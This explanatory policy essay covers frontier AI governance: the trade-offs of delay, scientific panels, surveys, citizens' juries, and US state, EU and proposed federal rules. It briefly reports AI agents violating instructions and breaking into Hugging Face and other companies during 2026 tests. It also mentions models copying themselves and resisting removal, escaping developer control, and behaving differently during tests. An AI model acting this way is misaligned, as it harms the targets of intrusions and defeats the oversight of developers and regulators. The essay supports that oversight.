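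If launching AI today carries a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 200 more years of life, launching now is worth 180 expected years per person. Waiting a year gives them up to one more ordinary year, a 1% chance of dying during it, and then a launch at the new level of risk. The two options are equal if the risk has fallen to 9.6%, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. Even if AI abolished death from natural causes, the risk would have to fall by only 0.9 points.

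If the risk today is only 1%, however, a year's delay has to halve it to be worthwhile. Whether people have good reason to want a delay or resent it therefore depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In Gan's example, a delay of about a year reduces the risk by far more than this test requires. A year spent only waiting for an understaffed agency to read a model's paperwork might not reduce it enough.

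The calculation ignores future generations. If they count, extinction is a much greater loss, while a year's delay still costs them very little.

It also averages over people whose interests conflict. Someone with a serious illness who can expect to live five more years has about a 20% chance of dying within a year. If AI would cure them and give them the same 200 years, launching now at a 10% risk gives them 180 expected years. Waiting a year gives them about 161, even if it removes the risk completely.

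## What guidance can scientists and the public give?

An economist can work out what a seriously ill person and a healthy person would each gain or lose by waiting for safer AI, but not whose preference should prevail. The signatories of the 2024 letter hoped that guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public would adequately reduce AI's risks, but they didn't say who should guide what.

Scientists can estimate what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. The public should have a say in how much risk to accept and who should benefit. Lawmakers have to turn these estimates and preferences into duties that developers can follow and officials can check.

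### Releasing a model that can break into computers

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of partners who would use it for defence, as AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) recounts. Anthropic made that decision itself. Suppose that a government had to decide about a similar model, with these invented figures for the first six months:

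- Releasing the model to everyone brings benefits of $6 billion.
- There is some chance, *p*, that criminals then use it to shut down hospitals across the country, which does $100 billion of harm.
- Releasing it only to defenders brings benefits of $2 billion. They can repair a lot of software before criminals get a similar model, so the chance of the attack falls by 80%.

In billions of dollars, public release is worth 6 − 100*p* and release to defenders is worth 2 − 20*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5%. The table also shows what happens if the harm counts double.

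| Chance of attack after public release | Public release | Defenders only | Public release, harm counted double | Defenders only, harm counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 8% | −2.0 | 0.4 | −10.0 | −1.2 |

Scientists would estimate *p*, and they would probably disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software, but they are unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The answer depends partly on how quickly hospitals install software fixes, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

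If the scientists' estimates run from 1% to 3%, they differ by a factor of three, but the disagreement doesn't affect the decision because public release is the better choice at every estimate. If the estimates run from 3% to 8%, the disagreement matters, and the government should pay for more research before it decides.

Now suppose people think that closing hospitals is twice as bad as its monetary cost indicates, because the patients who die had no say and gained little from the model. Public release is then best only if *p* is below 2.5%, so someone who believes the 3% estimate should switch to releasing the model only to defenders. If *p* is 8%, nobody should get the model. The scientific evidence is the same as before, and an expert on malware has no special authority on whether to count a patient's death double.

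Lawmakers could require an outside evaluator to run certain hacking tests on each model, and require that any model scoring above a set level go to defenders first, for 90 days. If the law only told developers to release a model when its benefits exceed its risks, each developer would use its own estimates of both. Scientists would design the tests, and how low to set the level would depend on how much risk the public will accept. Lawmakers would also have to decide who can extend the 90 days and who can change the tests when they go out of date.

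### Two scientific panels

Governments already have two international bodies to tell them what scientists know about AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules, and the United Nations' *FAQ* describes how its members were chosen.

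| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only | The Secretary-General picked 40 names from over 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them |
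| Role of industry | Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI review drafts | Members may come from industry but must disclose conflicts of interest |
| Subject | Risks that arise in the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Recommendations | None on specific policies | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

Neither body would tell a government whether to release the hacking model, so countries that would never agree on a policy can still accept the same account of the facts. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

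Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. In its preliminary report in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions was accumulating. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten days after that report came out. A yearly report can't keep up with developments this fast, although the UN panel may also publish short briefs at any time.

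The UN panel also found that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share. This is a problem for the letter's third premise, because scientists can't give good guidance about systems they can't examine. Some outside oversight therefore has to come before the guidance that is supposed to make oversight work.

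According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel includes a finding only if there is broad scientific consensus on it. This keeps a few members' extreme views out of the findings, but it can also leave out information that lawmakers need. If a third of the experts think a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the rest think the chance is tiny, the panel has no consensus to report, but a lawmaker would still want to know about the disagreement. The panel's mandate does cover disagreements, and the British delegate asked the members to publish their procedure for handling them.

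The chairs have also made their own statements. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about the state of science, but a fairly weak one, because lawmakers need to know how likely the harm is. Ressa says that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". She may be right, but this is a political judgement about companies and markets, and a panel of scientists has no more authority on that than anyone else.

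Agreement between the two bodies means less than it seems to, because some of the same people work on both. Bengio, who endorsed the 2024 letter, leads both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the report draws on more than one camp. Arvind Narayanan, also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, see AI as a fairly normal technology.

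Many AI experts depend on the industry. The UN panel notes that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, which means much of the best knowledge is inside them. Two of the panel's members, Joëlle Barral and Silvio Savarese, have held senior research jobs at Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

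Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave out many of the people who understand the models best, and it wouldn't remove every bias. LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, has received money from donors who worry a great deal about AI, and a scientist they fund also has something to lose by finding little to worry about. A panel can include people with different biases, and it can publish reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies, as the UN's climate panel does. If OpenAI asked the writers to soften a paragraph, readers could then see the request and how the writers responded.

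### How far experts disagree

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%.

The wording mattered even more for timelines. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could fully take over every *occupation*, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. A lawmaker who reads that "experts expect" something by a certain date should check what the experts were asked.

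These forecasts are now three years old. Bengio and colleagues avoid giving a single date for any such milestone. They think it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically because AI starts to accelerate AI research.

More discussion doesn't reliably lead experts to agree. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The organisers then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After about two months, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%.

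Lawmakers can't wait for these people to agree, but some measures are worth taking whichever group is right. A rough calculation for 340 million Americans, using Jones's figure of $10 million per life, shows why. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is a yearly risk of about 0.005%, or an expected loss of about $170 billion a year to Americans alone. The specialists' 3% amounts to about $1,300 billion a year.

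Suppose that compulsory audits would remove just one-hundredth of the risk. The table compares the value of the audits with two possible costs.

| | Superforecasters' estimate | AI specialists' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of removing 1% of the risk | $1.7 billion | $13 billion |
| Audits of a dozen developers at $5 million each ($0.06 billion) | Worth it | Worth it |
| The same audits, if they also cost each developer $380 million in delayed sales ($4.6 billion in total) | Not worth it | Worth it |

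So the two groups should agree on audits that don't delay releases, though they have good reason to disagree about the rest. The 1% is a guess, and a developer's lost sales are not the same as the public's lost benefits. But a lawmaker who doesn't know whom to believe can safely start with measures that cause little delay.

For more burdensome measures, she can use the kind of rule Winter and Bullock suggest, which takes effect only if a specified danger appears. She asks the worried group and the sceptics what evidence would change their minds, and makes the strict duties depend on that evidence. For example, developers might need official permission to train larger models once an evaluator has shown that a model can copy itself to other computers and resist removal. The sceptics lose little by accepting this rule, because they don't expect models to do this soon, and the worried group gets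 a rule that is ready in advance. The rule works only if someone notices when the condition is met, which is harder if models behave differently during tests. Whoever wrote the rule must also keep it when it starts to restrict developers, unlike Anthropic, which dropped its pledge to pause.

### What do surveys show?

Surveys consistently find that most Americans want AI developers to face more outside control. It is less clear what they would give up for it.

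In one of the better survey questions, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 California adults in English and Spanish in June and July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Majorities put safety ahead of innovation and thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. In a Carnegie survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians supported compulsory testing, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

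Seventy percent of the Californians surveyed by Klaus and colleagues said AI was important to the country's economic growth and competitiveness. But 68% thought large companies would benefit and only 35% thought small ones would, and half expected the local job market to get worse within three years. Many of them seem to share the combined position of the 2024 letter, and also to worry about who gets the money.

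The wording of poll questions affects the answers. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger rules, found in June 2026 that American voters preferred a required review of the most capable models before release to a voluntary one by nearly three to one. In the same month, AIPI (2026) introduced a question about government testing by explaining that the tests would cover "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". People who have just read about nuclear attacks are unlikely to give much weight to the administrative burden of testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asks more mildly whether people support or oppose having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment, but the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

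None of these questions mentions a benefit that the respondent would personally lose. Even Gallup's "more slowly" is easy to accept when respondents don't know what would be delayed. A harder question would be: "A rule would halve a 2% chance of a catastrophe, but new cancer drugs would arrive a year later. Would you support it?" Support would probably fall, but it would take a poll to find out by how much.

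People can also support a rule without caring much about it. In April 2026 the polling company DHM Research asked 500 Californians about the state's biggest problem, and by far the most common answers were cost of living and inflation (Sektnan, *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*).

By November AI had apparently become an election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll with a similar result. They write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, although it is unclear what action voters want.

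The exit poll gives very unclear guidance because its question combined AI with data centres. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill may have no opinion on testing frontier models. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll shows that politicians can no longer ignore the subject, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how much risk people will accept.

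### Giving people time to think

Most people who answer a survey have thought about the question for only a few seconds. In a deliberative experiment, organisers choose a group that resembles the population, give its members balanced information, let them question experts and ask for their conclusions after hours or days of discussion.

In 2019, two citizens' juries in England weighed a benefit of AI against a protection. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. They chose between a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions and a less accurate one that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most preferred accuracy. For choosing job applicants and dealing with offenders, they tended to want explanations. The British data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, used the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

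This pattern makes sense, because a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether the rejection was fair. If researchers had only asked people whether AI should be "explainable", a large majority would have said yes, and the results would not have shown this difference.

Deliberation can also make people more positive about AI's effects. This happened in 2023, when Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots.

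Governments have used such groups less for frontier AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, chose 60 people by lot to discuss AI over three weekends. They broadly welcomed AI, as long as people stayed in control of it. But negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the citizens could not influence the most important decision.

Developers have asked the public for advice too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that had wide support. About half of these overlapped in substance with the company's own rules. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of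 more than 1,000 people around the world with its rules for its models' behavior. Where people disagreed with the rules, it changed some and declined to change others.

So the companies acted on some of what they heard, but they had asked only how a model should behave after release. They hadn't asked whether to release it or what risk of catastrophe would be acceptable, and they chose which advice to follow. Public input of this kind can improve a product, but it doesn't constrain the developer any more than a customer survey does.

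### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

One objection to asking the public is that most people know very little about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. If the experts are right, giving the public more influence could deprive everyone of large benefits.

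However, majorities of both groups also worried that government regulation of AI would not go far enough. How much risk to accept for how much benefit is the public's choice, and people can make it without knowing how a neural network works, just as a patient can decide whether to have an operation after the surgeon explains the odds. The English jurors were able to say when they would want an explanation from an AI system, even though they couldn't have built one.

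A more serious difficulty is that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities and large numbers. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to risks from AI in the same way, a lawmaker can't use a poll to decide whether to accept a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

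Britain dealt with a similar problem over nuclear power. In 1987 Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed power station at Sizewell, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that people could argue about them. The regulator did so the following year. Its guidance eventually set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public. Below that level, the operator must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

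Ordinary people didn't choose the number, but they could see it, compare it with familiar risks such as driving, and complain to politicians who could change it. Frontier AI has no such figure. The risk ceiling in Gan's economic example was about 1% a month, or 11% a year. If loss of control meant death for everyone, that would be more than 1,000 times the British limit. The ceiling is only illustrative, and no government has adopted it. But any developer that releases a powerful model implicitly accepts some level of risk on everyone's behalf, and it doesn't have to say what that level is.

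Copying the British limit would not be enough. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or a pump will fail and combine the estimates, but nobody can yet show that an AI model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A law that demanded proof would either forbid all frontier models or lead developers to produce impressive calculations that nobody believed. A published limit would still be useful as a target. Officials would have to turn it into checks, such as the hacking tests in the example, and explain why a model that passes them plausibly meets the limit.

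### People in countries that don't build AI

A catastrophe would also affect countries that don't build AI. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

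This can leave dangers undetected. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also describes a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which an evaluator in San Francisco may never think to test for.

The UN panel gives these countries a say in establishing the facts, since no more than two of its members may have the same nationality. They have no vote on any release, and the United States does not want them to have one. According to the Inquirer, an American official said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. That is a reasonable worry about who would sit on a world regulator, but it isn't a reason for Kenyans to accept a risk that only Americans and Chinese have agreed to.

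Smaller countries have some power as customers, because a developer that might resist one of them would hesitate to lose many markets at once. Nearly 30 of them supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing the Finnish foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to persuade the largest developers to follow safety guidelines.

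Listening to more of the world wouldn't necessarily make oversight stricter. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the Chinese delegate wanted it to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue", and the developing countries' spokeswoman talked about health, education and public services. Poorer people may also accept more risk, as they do in Jones's cautious model. For example, a mother in a village without a doctor might accept a riskier AI than a Californian would if it could diagnose her child.

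## What have lawmakers decided, and where do their proposals differ?

In early December 2026, no American federal law required a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it or to let an outsider check its safety work. The binding rules came from the European Union and a few American states. Members of Congress had written many proposals but passed none.

### The rules that already bind developers

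California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

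California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a developer that published a low standard and met it would comply. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change which developers the law covers.

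New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state's law lets officials block a model's release. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from January 2028.

Two other California measures concern those who audit or certify AI developers and systems. SB 813 originally proposed, in 2025, that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a register of AI auditors. Neither original version required developers to undergo an audit.

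The EU's AI Act is much stronger. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or about $1.4 billion for a company that earned as much every quarter as Anthropic did in the second.

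Europe can already take a model off the market, a power that Congress is still debating. But the Act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe. It gives the Commission much less power over a model that an American developer is still testing in the United States, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is not a law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, although it leaves room for later regulation. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls and let an independent board committee oversee the results.

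Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can offer them, but she is right about the omission. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work and still say it had kept its commitment.

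### Four proposals for a federal law

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. They introduced the bill itself on 23 July. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), can be compared with three other documents:

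- a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress, which a law firm summarises in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)
- a blueprint from June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)
- a letter to the Senate from 20 organisations and five individuals, which ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published on 16 September.

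Those five people include Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the 2024 letter, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint | Coalition letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered?** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (figures from its June framework) | Large developers and the most capable models; no figures | "Advanced AI systems"; no figures |
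| **Who checks them?** | A private auditor every year; at the biggest companies, also a verifier licensed by the government | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A private auditor every year, a federal testing centre before release, and certified private assessors | Independent auditors, with government setting the standards |
| **Who can stop a model?** | The Secretary of Commerce, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if it presents a near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Nobody | Unspecified, but the standards must be enforceable |
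| **What happens to state law?** | States lose the power to impose duties on developers in three areas, with no expiry date | Overrides some state laws in the same three areas | Overrides state laws on the same risks | States may go further than Congress |

The three areas are disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and the reporting of incidents.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Crowell & Moring list a bill planned by Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, that would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Another bill, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for hacking by their agents.

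The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four proposals with published legal wording, so its definitions can be tested. The verifier must judge whether each of the biggest developers has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these levels as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

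This is a weak test. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if a $1 billion safeguard could cut the chance of disaster to 1%, because the definition doesn't take into account whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk. British nuclear regulators do consider this, even when a plant is already within the risk limit.

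The test also lets a developer justify a larger risk by persuading its verifier to expect a larger benefit, such as a cure for cancer. Competent people disagree enormously about both the benefits and the risks. However, the bill does require each verifier to submit its methods to the government before it gets a licence.

### Exempting small companies

All the drafters say they want to protect innovation, and they most often try to do so with a size threshold. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

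The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

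This protects start-ups well. But a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending figure to move up a tier. A laboratory that raised $15 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would need no framework or auditor, and it would have to report on its model only if it released it. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a company, because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

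The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would open another gap over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years. A developer could then build a model with that ability without being covered at all, and officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the threshold. The sponsors have a reason to allow increases, because ordinary models will use more computing power as it gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover harmless ones. Both problems are reasons to let officials move the threshold in either direction.

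Khan (2026) raises the opposite worry, that audits and tests could become a costly barrier for a start-up just as it grows big enough to compete with the leaders. Khan's commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI promises not to lock in today's industry structure, but Khan notes that it doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. This seems a minor problem in the FRONTIER Act, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

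### Narrow lists of risks

Lawmakers also limit which dangers their bills cover. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

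With a short list, developers know what to prepare for, and officials can less easily use a safety law against a chatbot whose politics they dislike. But the list leaves out much of what worried the signatories of the 2024 letter, such as manipulation and deeper inequality. The damage threshold applies to a "single incident," so if criminals used a model for a thousand separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage, none would come close to it, even though the total would be $10 billion. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which rules out most military uses.

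Anthropic's list of grounds for blocking a model is shorter still. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models over four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. According to Baker Botts, the later draft would let the government block a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research is no longer a separate ground, though by then Anthropic was saying that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research.

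The break-ins of 2026 show how these lists would work in practice. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed did anything like $1 billion of damage, so an official who wanted to stop one of the models would have had to argue that it might soon do something far worse than break into one company. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is wider than its blocking power, because developers would have to report any loss of control, whatever the damage. The government would therefore probably have learned of the break-ins but had no clear right to stop the models responsible.

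### Should federal law replace state law?

The most contested part of these proposals is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

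The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

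Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replies that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, but pressure can still weaken or block them. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a law requiring safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and that it then failed in the senate.

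The case for a single national rule is that a company can't easily obey fifty different ones. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that compliance costs fall hardest on small businesses.

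His example is about websites, but frontier safety laws cover a handful of very rich companies and mostly require the same things. A developer meets both New York's and California's deadlines if it reports incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when someone could soon die or be seriously injured. OpenAI itself writes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share common requirements. Preemption would save frontier developers some legal fees now, but its main value to them is protection from new requirements that state legislatures might add later.

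The FRONTIER Act isn't obviously weaker than the state laws that exist today, though opponents say that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones. Unlike SB 53, it requires audits and lets an official stop a model, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation accrue daily. State attorneys general who opt in could help enforce it. The bigger loss would be the states' power to respond to dangers that Congress hasn't foreseen. OpenAI praises states as laboratories that developed the ideas Congress should now copy, which it calls "reverse federalism". But if the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had far fewer of those ideas to copy, and a permanent ban would leave it with fewer ideas for the next set of problems.

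Some critics are still objecting to an older draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December, criticizing a three-year freeze on state laws. That limit was in the June draft, which covered all state laws on how developers build models. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiration date. It would probably leave in place California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which the June draft would have overridden.

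Timing is another problem. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, nobody will regulate developers in the meantime. She was writing about OpenAI's blueprint, but the FRONTIER Act has the same flaw. Its ban on state rules has no delayed start date, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. If the bill became law in July 2027, California could immediately lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal requirement might not take effect until July 2028.

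Even that depends on the word "new", because the bill forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new" obligations on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court might instead read "new" as protecting duties that already existed when the federal law passed.

In November, Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The coalition had asked for much the same. Floor preemption would prevent a race to the bottom, but somebody must decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit by a licensed verifier and a state requires one every six months by any competent firm. The state's audits are more frequent but possibly worse. Congress could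 avoid most such disputes by letting states add duties without removing any federal ones. The developer in this example would then need both kinds of audit, and industry would lose the uniformity it wants.

### Developers who help to write the rules

The coalition's main demand is that government, "not AI companies", set the safety standards. Developers have heavily influenced the existing laws. The state laws grew out of safety frameworks that Anthropic and others published, and Anthropic lobbied for those laws. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have now offered Congress their own plans.

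AI developers know things that legislators need to know, and accepting their help doesn't mean that the result will suit them. For example, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, even though audits are a real burden on the company.

Developers' interests show more clearly in what their proposals leave out. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, but only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan says such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep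 up. Anyone who kept CAISI's budget small would therefore weaken the test.

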